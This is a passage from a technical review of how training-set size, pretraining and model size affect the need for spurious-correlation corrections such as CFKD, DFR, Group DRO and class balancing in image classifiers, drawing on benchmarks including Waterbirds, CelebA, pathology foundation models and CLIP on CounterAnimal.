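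They counted a patch as having a lot of tissue if tissue covered at least 10% of it, and repeated the analysis with a threshold of 3%. These are the WGAs, averaged over three runs:

| Training and selection | 10% threshold | 3% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, chosen by average accuracy over the two classes | 63.8% | 48.9% |
| Ordinary training, chosen by WGA | 73.5% | 69.5% |
| GERNE, chosen by WGA | 80.9% | 76.4% |

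Choosing the ordinary network by WGA added 10 and 21 points at the two thresholds, and GERNE added about 7 more at each. Delzer and Bender chose their uncorrected networks by plain validation accuracy, but chose the corrected ones by AGA or by the teacher's feedback. Their gains over ordinary training therefore include any gain from better selection alone. That share is probably smaller than in the tumour study, because most minority groups had only two validation images.

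## What happens to the advantage as the training set grows?

The 2025 CFKD study provides the most direct evidence. It compared CFKD with ordinary training, DFR and RR-ClArC at different training-set sizes, using the Squares and smile tasks at a correlation of 0.96. CFKD already did well with 1,000 images and improved further with more. The other three did badly with few images and then improved faster than CFKD, but none caught up with it at any size tested.

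CFKD's lead therefore shrank but did not disappear. However, RR-ClArC already did well on Squares with 1,000 images, reaching an AGA of 78.6% while ordinary training and DFR were barely better than guessing.

### How much a narrowing gap means

CFKD's advantage was bound to narrow somewhat, because it already scored 94.5% on Squares with 1,000 training images. If CFKD kept removing the same share of ordinary training's errors as it did with 1,000 images, it would gain only 0.11 points on Squares and 0.42 points on the smile task for each point that ordinary training gained. A narrower advantage therefore does not by itself show that CFKD became less useful.

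It is also unclear whether DFR and RR-ClArC improve more than ordinary training as the training set grows, because all three narrow their gap with CFKD. DFR's advantage on Squares was only 1 point at 1,000 images, so it had little room to shrink, and more images per minority group should help DFR.

Both tasks have simple confounders, which a generator can change more easily than gender or a hospital's colour cast. On harder tasks, CFKD might start lower, and other methods might then overtake it.

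The teacher's reliability could also matter more when the training set is large. Suppose an expert replaces the oracle and misjudges 5% of counterfactuals. While the classifier still relies on the confounder, perhaps 90% of its counterfactuals change only the confounder, and just 0.6% of the counterfactuals the expert accepts have a wrong label. Once the classifier has learned from more data to use the core feature, perhaps only 10% of its counterfactuals change the confounder alone. The expert would then accept far fewer counterfactuals, but 32% of them would have a wrong label. CFKD therefore needs a more reliable teacher for a good classifier than for a bad one, although a few wrong labels do less damage in a large training set.

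### Too few images, or too few exceptions?

In the companion experiment at 1,000 images, the scores of ordinary training, DFR and RR-ClArC fell sharply as the correlation rose. CFKD's score was very stable on Squares and fairly stable on the smile task. The total number of images stayed the same, so a general shortage of images cannot explain the fall.

Raising the correlation does reduce the minority count, however. This table shows how the two are related, along with the number of images that would give the same minority count at a correlation of 0.96:

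| Correlation | Images where the cue matches the label | Images per minority group in 1,000 | Total needed for the same count at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 250 | 25,000 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 50 | 5,000 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 0.96 | 98% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

Comparing the two experiments could show whether the minority count or the strength of the correlation matters more. A set of 1,000 images at a correlation of 0.6 and a set of 10,000 at 0.96 both have 100 images in each minority group. If only the count mattered, a method would score about the same on both. A higher score on the smaller set would probably be due to the weaker correlation, while a higher score on the larger set would mean that the extra majority images must have helped. The researchers do not make this comparison.

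At a correlation of 1, the minority groups are empty, so the training set contains no exceptions to the spurious correlation. DFR needs such exceptions to build a balanced set, and RR-ClArC needs them to compare images of one class with and without the confounder, so neither method can run. CFKD still worked, so the 1,000 images evidently contained enough information about the core feature for it to use, with help from its generator and teacher.

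In the extreme case where every image, old or new, fits the spurious correlation, adding images does not help. A method that uses outside knowledge could then keep its full advantage at any training-set size.

However, CFKD also brings an improvement at a correlation of zero, where DFR is the same as ordinary training because the groups are already balanced. The researchers attribute this improvement to other confounders that nobody had identified. Part of CFKD's advantage at 0.96 may therefore be unrelated to the watermark or the background. That part should shrink with more data if the other confounders arose by chance in a small sample.

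### The same task with and without a confounder

An experiment with a different correction method separates these two parts more clearly. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, gave the network a mask for each training image, marking the part that justifies the label. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the whole network on the labels, as in ordinary training.
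2. Blank out everything outside the mask and compute the features of what remains. Then adjust one added layer so that the features of the full image become more like those of the masked image.

The second step minimises

KL(softmax f(x′) ‖ softmax m(f(x)))

where x is the full image, x′ is the masked one, f is the part of the network that computes features and m is the added layer. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Only m changes in this step. Earlier methods added a penalty for looking at the wrong pixels to the ordinary loss, and Tao and Shokri argue that the two goals can then pull the same weights in opposite directions.

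One of their tasks uses simple grey drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, and cats, which have round ones. In a second version, they added a small square to the top left corner of every training image of a fox and to the top right corner of every training image of a cat. The test images had no squares. They trained 30 small networks for each setting. The table shows average test accuracy and the advantage of using masks, in points:

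| Training images | Ordinary, no squares | Masks, no squares | Advantage | Ordinary, squares | Masks, squares | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59.4% | 75.0% | 15.6 | 62.0% | 72.9% | 10.9 |
| 100 | 62.1% | 79.9% | 17.8 | 57.0% | 72.7% | 15.7 |
| 500 | 75.4% | 87.4% | 12.0 | 61.1% | 69.8% | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 83.7% | 90.3% | 6.6 | 60.1% | 72.8% | 12.7 |
| 1,500 | 88.1% | 92.0% | 3.9 | – | – | – |

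Without the squares, the advantage shrinks by three quarters as the training set grows from 50 to 1,500 images. With them, the advantage has no clear trend, and ordinary training does no better with 1,000 images than with 50. The ordinarily trained networks had standard deviations of 12 to 15 points without the squares, so each average is uncertain by 2 or 3 points. If the spread was similar with the squares, the ups and downs in the last column could easily be due to chance.

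In this task, the harm from the confounding squares appears only as the training set grows. At 50 images, ordinary training does about equally badly with and without the squares, because the model has hardly learned to tell the heads apart. At 1,000 images, it gets 39.9% of test images wrong with squares and 16.3% without, so the squares account for 23.6 points, most of the error.

Even with masks, the squares lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 72.8% at 1,000 training images. The masks' advantage remained large mainly because ordinary training performed so poorly.

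This test is extreme because the squares match the label in every training image. With a 98/2 split, a larger set would contain some exceptions, and a model trained in the ordinary way could learn from them. The drawings are also much simpler than photographs, and 1,500 images is still a small training set.

Masks also made accuracy more consistent. At 1,000 images without squares, its standard deviation was 1.7 points with masks and 11.6 points without them. Some of the average advantage may come from a few training runs without masks that had very low accuracy.

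Masks also replace proportionally fewer images as the training set grows. Without squares, 50 images with masks were worth about 500 without, or ten times as many. But 500 with masks were worth slightly less than 1,500 without, or at most three times as many. Tao and Shokri estimate that a label costs 1.2 cents and a mask 3.6 cents, and conclude that masks can be cheaper than collecting more labels. If unlabelled images are free, labels and masks for 50 images cost $2.40, against $6 for 500 labels. For 500 images they cost $24, against $18 for 1,500 labels, so buying more labels is the better choice at that size. With squares, no tested number of images without masks matched the results with masks.

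An advantage can also appear to rise before it falls. When only 10% of the drawings were foxes, with no squares, the advantage of masks was 5.5 points at 50 images, 7.6 at 100, 8.1 at 500 and 0.2 at 1,000. The differences among the first three are within the noise, but the drop at 1,000 is harder to explain by chance. The largest training set had 100 foxes, compared with 5 in the smallest.

### Subsets of Waterbirds and CelebA

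Dharmasiri and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on a standard benchmark, Waterbirds, by training on random subsets of it. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy (WGA) fell substantially. A random tenth of Waterbirds contains, on average, only five or six waterbirds on land.

Random subsets keep roughly the same group proportions, so adding data without changing those proportions does help ordinary training on this benchmark. However, the comparison doesn't include a correction method trained on the same subsets, and a method's advantage could still grow if its accuracy rose faster than that of ordinary training.

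Two studies suggest that correction methods benefit mostly from minority images. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) describes a method that trains a network on one part of the data, then uses Group DRO to retrain only the last layer on another part. Removing images outside the minority groups did not significantly change the method's final group performance.

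*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that training on equal numbers of images from each group rivals more elaborate methods. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves only 224 images on Waterbirds (56 per group) and 5,548 on CelebA (1,387 per group). The paper concludes that these benchmarks "seem solvable with small data". Either the tasks are too easy or reweighting methods fail to make good use of the images left out of the balanced subset. For these methods, CelebA is effectively much smaller than its full training set of 162,770 images.

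Discarding images still has a cost when the smallest group is tiny. The study of independent splits compared three ways of retraining the last layer:

| Retraining method | WGA, Waterbirds | WGA, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized groups, discarding the rest | 81.1% | 86.1% |
| Extra weight on rare groups | 87.1% | 85.0% |
| Group DRO | 90.2% | 90.4% |

On Waterbirds, keeping all the images and reweighting them was 6 points better than discarding most of them, but on CelebA it was 1 point worse. This fits the idea that once a balanced subset has enough images from each group, adding more from the large groups helps little. But the two datasets also differ in many ways other than size.

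Training length can also affect such comparisons. In the 2021 study, reweighting methods sometimes lost accuracy over long training, while models trained on group-balanced subsets kept theirs even without strong weight decay. A reweighting method that seems to lose its advantage at one training-set size may just have been trained for too long.

### What remains on the full benchmarks

If ordinary training overcame spurious correlations with enough images, correction methods would have little to add on CelebA. They have a great deal to add. These are the WGAs on the full datasets in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025):

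| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 ± 2.4% | 46.9 ± 2.8% |
| Reweighting the groups | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 84.3 ± 1.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4 ± 1.1% | 88.9 ± 2.3% |

Group DRO improves worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by 16.5 points on Waterbirds and 42.0 on CelebA. DFR does about as well, with worst-group accuracies of 92.9% and 88.3% in the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues. Group DRO also narrows the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 23 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 48 to 4 on CelebA. Part of that narrowing comes from lower average accuracy, which falls by 4.6 points on Waterbirds and 2.4 on CelebA.

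The hair-colour task allows a rough comparison across sizes, since Delzer and Bender used photographs from the same collection. With about 1,000 images, their symmetric version had 8 training images in each minority group. The table shows WGA:

| Method | About 1,000 images | Full CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.2% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | 39.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | 35.8% | 88.3% |

Ordinary training improves by less than 9 points on the full set, while Group DRO's advantage over it rises from 1.2 points to 42.0 and DFR goes from slightly harmful to very useful. A larger training set can therefore increase the advantage of reweighting methods, because they need minority images. Their advantage must be close to zero when there are almost no such images, and it would fall again if ordinary training learned to classify every group well, which it is still far from doing on CelebA.

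*Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) describes Group DRO as one of the best-performing methods proposed so far. Group DRO's scores fit that description much better on the full benchmarks than with only a thousand training images.

The comparison is uncontrolled because the correlation is about 0.3 on full CelebA and 0.96 in the small version, and the networks and training procedures also differ. Pretraining probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since DFR reached 85.0% on full CelebA even with a randomly initialized network. Delzer and Bender argue that earlier studies, which often had plenty of minority images for validation, overestimated how robust correction methods would be in practice. Some of the 42 points may therefore reflect better model selection.

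Differences in tuning add to the uncertainty. Ordinary training's WGA on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% in the 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues to 80.1% in those by Joshi and colleagues. A difference that large could easily hide an effect of training-set size or be mistaken for one.

Missing group labels can eliminate the advantage on a medium-sized training set. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training got 60% of minority images right on Waterbirds, and Group DRO with every group label got 83%. When some labels were missing, Group DRO's accuracy fell to roughly 44%, lower than ordinary training. Worst-off DRO, a variant designed for missing labels, reached about 65%. Adding images helps these methods only to a limited extent if the images' groups are unknown.

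### Larger benchmarks with harder confounders

Waterbirds and CelebA may make spurious correlations look too easy to correct. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) points out that both datasets have only two classes, with two groups in each, and a spurious cue that networks learn very early in training. Cues that networks learn slowly are a greater problem for methods that have to infer the groups. More groups make the task harder for all methods, and more classes make it harder to improve worst-group accuracy without losing average accuracy.

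Joshi and colleagues introduced SpuCoAnimals to address such limitations. Group-balanced training from random weights reached a WGA of at most 49% on this dataset, far below the scores on CelebA. The size of its advantage is unknown without a matching score for ordinary training.

Spawrious, the benchmark of dogs against misleading backgrounds, contains about 152,000 images, and Lynch and colleagues report that leading group-robustness methods perform poorly on it. That total covers tasks at three levels of difficulty, so any one classifier learns from fewer images. Even so, correction methods can make many errors on a large dataset, particularly if the correlation is reversed at test time.

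### Generated counterexamples beyond a thousand images

CFKD outperforms Group DRO and DFR on small training sets, but the results on full CelebA are for Group DRO and DFR, not CFKD. The 2025 and 2026 CFKD studies do not test it on Waterbirds or on CelebA with its natural group proportions. In the 2026 experiments, Bender and colleagues used a version of the hair-colour task in which gender matched the label in 98% of the training images. Neither study therefore shows whether CFKD would still perform better on the full CelebA training set, which includes 1,387 blond men.

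The 2026 study does include a harder natural task. The classifier has to tell crocodiles from lizards in photographs from NICO++, a benchmark of objects in varied surroundings, and the confounder is the surroundings. The table shows gain, the share of ordinary training's errors that each method removed, with Squares for comparison. CFKD used the faster generator, DiDAE:

| Method | Squares | NICO++ |
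|---|---|---|
| DFR | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Group DRO | 20.8% | 5.4% |
| P-ClArC | 56.2% | −5.0% |
| RR-ClArC | 56.2% | 10.7% |
| CFKD | 80.1% | 16.3% |

CFKD came first on both tasks, but its lead in gain over the next best method fell from 24 points to less than 6. On NICO++ it raised AGA only from 57% to 64%. The scores for the other methods on NICO++ come from an earlier study, so small differences may be due to differences in setup. Bender and colleagues suggest that P-ClArC and RR-ClArC did poorly because the confounder was the whole background instead of a small artefact.

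These results suggest that the sample-size curves for Squares and the smile task may not hold for photographs in general. When the generator can isolate the confounder, CFKD performs well even with small training sets, well ahead of the other methods. On NICO++, its performance with small training sets is much lower, so a method that benefits more from additional minority images would need less improvement to match it.

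On full CelebA, CFKD could beat Group DRO by at most 11.1 points, because Group DRO already reaches a WGA of 88.9%. But Group DRO requires group labels, which CFKD does not, and ordinary training without them reaches 46.9%. On a large dataset without group labels, CFKD could therefore have an advantage of up to 53 points over ordinary training, provided that its generator and teacher can handle gender as well as they handle a watermark.

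## Do pretraining and larger models remove the need for correction?

The training-set sizes so far count only the labelled images for a single task. Many classifiers are first pretrained on a much larger collection of other images, often without labels. Pretraining can reduce the number of labelled images needed. If a network already represents tumour cells well, for example, it only needs labelled images to learn how much weight to give that feature. This is probably why DFR's WGA on Waterbirds was 39 points higher with a pretrained network than with a randomly initialised one.

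Labelled images also provide the exceptions that separate the core feature from the confounder. Pretraining usually cannot provide these, because it happens before anyone chooses the task. If the pretrained features represent both tumour cells and a hospital's colour cast, a classifier built on them can still rely on either.

### The tissue task with a pretrained network

In their 2025 study of CFKD, Bender and colleagues repeated the tissue task with UNI, a foundation model pretrained on microscope images of tissue. They again used 1,000 labelled images and a correlation of 0.96. In one version they fine-tuned UNI. In another they left it unchanged and trained only a linear readout, a single layer that turns its features into a label. The table shows AGA:

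| Starting point | Ordinary training | DFR | CFKD | CFKD's advantage | Share of errors CFKD removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random weights | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% | 23.4 points | 52% |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% | 2.7 points | 8% |
| UNI, linear readout | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% | 4.6 points | 16% |

Pretraining alone raised AGA by 12.6 points with fine-tuning and 15.3 points with the readout, and it needed no group labels, generator or teacher. With pretraining, CFKD's advantage fell to less than 5 points. The better baseline explains only part of that fall, because CFKD also removed a smaller share of the errors.

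Yet the highest score in the table comes from CFKD on a network without pretraining. RR-ClArC scored even higher from random weights, at 81.3%, but the researchers did not test it on UNI. CFKD's 3.5-point lead over the best pretrained version is too small to show that random weights are better, since DFR's score on this task differed by 8.7 points between two papers from the same group. The evidence that pretraining did not replace correction is clearer, because UNI without correction scored 8 to 11 points lower than the best corrected networks that started from random weights.

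Fine-tuning may have done worse than the readout because it changes the features themselves. Because 98% of the training images fit the spurious correlation, fine-tuning could make the features encode the colour cast more strongly, while the network memorises the few exceptions. The features would then contain little that DFR could use, which would be consistent with its gain of only 0.4 points on the fine-tuned network.

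### Features that encode both the disease and the hospital

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested classifiers trained on the features of UNI2-h, a later version of UNI. On tissue images from the Camelyon collection, they identified the biological class with a balanced accuracy of 98.6% and the confounder equally well.

These figures give a rough estimate of how well a readout could do with unlimited labelled data. Suppose the evidence for each class follows a bell curve, the core feature alone gives 98.6% accuracy, and the readout identifies the hospital without error. At a 98/2 split, the most accurate readout would give the hospital a weight of log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9 on the log-odds scale. It would then classify 99.9% of majority images and about 90% of minority images correctly, for an AGA of about 95%.

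UNI's score of 70.6% is far below that estimate. The estimate uses a later model and idealised features, but the size of the gap suggests the shortage of exceptions mattered more than the quality of the features. With only 10 labelled images in each minority group, many different readouts fit the data, including ones that rely mostly on the colour cast.

Other pathology models have the same problem. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues built PathoROB, a benchmark of about 100,000 tissue patches from 34 medical centres, and tested 20 foundation models on it. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, the models' features revealed the hospital of origin with 88% to 98% accuracy. One classifier labelled a malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. An earlier study of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation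 Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), traced classification errors to images of other classes from the same centre.

PathoROB's robustness index compares how often an image's nearest neighbours in feature space share its biology with how often they share its hospital. It ranges from near 0 when the hospital dominates to near 1 when biology does. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that the index had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of pretraining data. More pretraining data seems to help, although the models also differ in architecture, training method and data variety.

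Two models can also recognise tumours about equally well but differ greatly in robustness. On Camelyon, UNI2-h and Virchow2 had accuracies on the biological class within 0.2 points of each other, but UNI2-h had a robustness index of 0.515 and Virchow2 had 0.806. Replacing UNI with a more robust model might therefore have changed the tissue results considerably.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether hospital information in the features affects diagnoses. They trained classifiers of whole microscope slides on features from six pathology models. They raised the correlation between class and hospital from 0 to 1 in five steps while keeping the number of training slides fixed. In the test slides, hospital and class were uncorrelated. As the training correlation rose, accuracy fell across the models and datasets, in most cases substantially.

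Each model's score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the whole range of correlations, so it reflects both robustness and general skill at the task. On breast-cancer slides from the CAMELYON16 collection, UNI2 scored 63.6% and CONCH, which learned from images paired with text, scored 79.1%. KEEP, another model trained on images and text, encoded the hospital only weakly but scored just 54.8% with the same method of combining patches into a slide. Weak encoding of the confounder does not help if the features also represent the disease poorly.

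In the same study, ComBat, a standard correction that adjusts the mean and spread of the features from each hospital, lowered the average score in 34 of 48 combinations and raised it in 14. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) had better results with a more targeted correction, which fine-tuned the pathology models themselves. The robustness index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366 for every model and tended towards about 0.9, while the features separated the classes almost as well as before. Such a correction still has to be made, though one could serve many later tasks.

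### When pretraining suppresses the core feature

A confounder in the pretrained features matters less if the core feature is there too, because training on a balanced set of images can then shift weight from the confounder to the core feature. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found cases in which pretraining had largely left out the core feature. They used BiLRP, which shows which parts of two images make a network treat them as similar.

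In photographs of fish, three pretrained networks (SimCLR, BarlowTwins and CLIP) responded to the people holding the fish and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to how the networks learned. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learned to match different crops of the same photograph, which they can often do using only a person in the centre. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. Faces and printed text are useful for this, so CLIP tends to emphasise them.

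To measure the effect, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the networks' features and tested them on images in which the cue no longer predicted the class:

| Task and network | Original test images | Cue no longer informative |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks, CLIP (logo added to every image) | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Fish, SimCLR (only images with people) | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Fish, BarlowTwins (only images with people) | 83.1% | 75.6% |

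These losses are moderate, so the features must still have carried some information about the trucks and fish. The problem was worse in a medical example, which combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from one source with 535 X-rays from a second, more varied source that included the COVID-19 cases. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall, but on the second source it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients without it. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated X-rays as similar because of text printed on them.

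### Larger collections of photographs

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for spurious features in ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes. They found the main ways in which a network's features varied within each class, and people marked those that showed something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class and turned up 322 spurious features in 233 classes. For 100 of these features, the researchers built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs per feature that showed it without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird.

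A classifier's score is the probability that it rates a real hummingbird as more likely to be a hummingbird than it rates an empty feeder, averaged over the 100 features. A perfect score is 1. The table compares networks of the same type after different pretraining, with final training on the standard ImageNet classes in every case:

| Network | No pretraining | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Pretrained on LAION-2B |
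|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.879 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | – |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, roughly halved the gap to a perfect score. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes there. Pretraining therefore provides labelled exceptions, such as pictures of feeders whose correct label is not "hummingbird". The networks still relied heavily on some features, including flags as a sign of flagpoles. Pretraining on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned images from the web, did not help ConvNeXt-L as much.

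Correction still helped after pretraining. SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues' method, removes the positive contribution of a known spurious feature from a class's score without retraining the network. It raised ConvNeXt-L's score from 0.803 to 0.819 without pretraining, and from 0.910 to 0.913 after ImageNet-21k pretraining. ViT-B improved by about the same amount in both cases (0.009 and 0.008). Test accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points.

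Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found a more troubling pattern when they pasted objects onto different backgrounds. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a ViT-Base that had CLIP pretraining and then fine-tuning on ImageNet. These are the accuracies for objects in the centre of the picture:

| Object's share of the picture | ResNet-50, original background | CLIP ViT-Base, original background | ResNet-50, random background | CLIP ViT-Base, random background |
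|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 38.6% | 44.8% | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 63.7% | 28.4% | 28.6% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 71.3% | 46.6% | 46.4% |

The pretrained network was 5 to 7 points more accurate when the background matched the object, but no more accurate when it did not. The table does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the two networks also differ in architecture and the pasted rectangles look artificial. But it does show that accuracy can improve on ordinary pictures without improving on pictures that break the correlation.

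### More data, better data and larger CLIP models

Spurious ImageNet includes only pictures that fooled at least two of four ImageNet classifiers, so it may miss confounders that affect other models. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a dataset built around the failures of CLIP. It contains 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal, each against a background on which one CLIP model did either well or badly. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

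Wang and colleagues then tested other CLIP models, which made it possible to compare pretraining data and model size separately. The networks in the table run from the smallest, B/16, to the largest, bigG/14. The last column divides the error on unusual backgrounds by the error on usual ones:

| Pretraining data | Network | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop in points | Ratio of errors |
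|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| LAION-2B | L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| LAION-2B | H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| LAION-2B | G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| LAION-2B | bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| DataComp-1B | L/14 | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| DFN-2B | L/14 | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.1 |

The quality of the training data mattered more than its quantity. DataComp-1B is about half the size of LAION-2B but more carefully filtered. With the same L/14 network, the drop was 9.4 points for DataComp-1B and 16.0 for LAION-2B. Among networks trained on LAION-2B, the largest had about half the drop of the smallest. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data make CLIP more robust, but more data alone does not necessarily help.

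Larger models and better data reduced errors on usual and unusual backgrounds by similar proportions, so an unusual background still nearly doubled the error rate. This suggests that they made the classifier better at recognising animals in general, but did not clearly make it depend less on the background.

Later work questions how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) used heatmaps to sort the errors of a B/16 CLIP model on CounterAnimal. The share it attributed to the background was nearly the same in the easy group (6.2%) and the hard group (7.3%). Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separated the animals from their backgrounds before classifying them. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps stayed at around 10% and 6%, so reliance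 on the background cannot be the only cause.

Edits meant to change only the background can still lower a pretrained model's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points. The loss was close to zero for three classes and more than 50 points for three others. Flaws in the edited images may account for some of the loss.

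Larger CLIP models also did better in *From What to How* (2025), which tested whether they could tell real members of a class from misleading pictures, including some with features that Neuhaus and colleagues found. CLIP was more robust to these than ordinary linear classifiers, but worse when pictures contained printed words or when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane".

Classifiers built on recent models that learn from images alone can also rely on spurious features. Bender and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout on DINOv3 to tell freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet. Its AGA was already 96.4%, with groups defined by class and the presence of rail tracks, but counterfactuals showed that a view down the tracks could still change its prediction. One round of CFKD raised AGA to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the remaining errors. That gain might matter in a safety-critical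 use, but the uncorrected classifier would be good enough for many purposes.

### Larger networks need balanced classes

Model size also matters when a pretrained network is fine-tuned. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that larger networks could do worse on the worst group, while Pham and colleagues (2021) found that they did no harm. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) argue that both accounts omit class balance. They fine-tuned pretrained image and text networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, with and without class balancing, which gives each class equal representation and needs no group labels.

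With suitable balancing, larger networks raised WGA by up to 12 points when they could fit every training example, and by up to 40 points when they could not. The second case includes a text task on which even the largest network never fitted all the training data, so the gain for image networks that can memorise their training set should be closer to 12 points. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger networks did not improve WGA or made it worse. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated the 2021 experiments with balanced classes, increasing network size helped much more on Waterbirds than in the original experiments. On CelebA, balancing raised WGA at every size but did not change how WGA varied with size for the older ResNets.

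The right kind of balancing depends on which class contains the minority images. Discarding images from the larger class works on CelebA because the blond men are in the smaller class, so all of them remain and their share of the training set rises from 0.9% to about 2.9%. On Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1. Reducing the landbird class to the size of the waterbird class leaves only about 56 of the 184 images of landbirds on water, and WGA falls.

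Sampling the smaller class more often keeps every image but repeats the same few minority images many times. On CelebA, WGA first rose and then collapsed as training continued, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and propose discarding only some of the larger class, then sampling the two classes equally often. On Waterbirds, reducing the ratio to 2 to 1 before sampling gave a WGA of 81.1%, the best of the methods they compared. On CelebA, discarding images until the classes were equal was still best, at 74.1%.

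The CelebA score is far above what ordinary training usually achieves, but DFR, which uses group labels, scored higher on both datasets with an older type of network. The gap may remain because balancing the classes does not balance the groups within them. LaBonte and colleagues found that, even after class balancing, minority-group features nearly always varied more along their main direction than majority-group features in the same class, which may make minority images harder to classify.

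Class balancing also changes nothing in the symmetric versions of the thousand-image tasks, because the classes are already the same size. There are as many smiling faces as unsmiling ones, for example, and the imbalance is entirely within each class. A larger pretrained network might still do better there, but the classifier would have to use the same few exceptions to learn to ignore the watermark.
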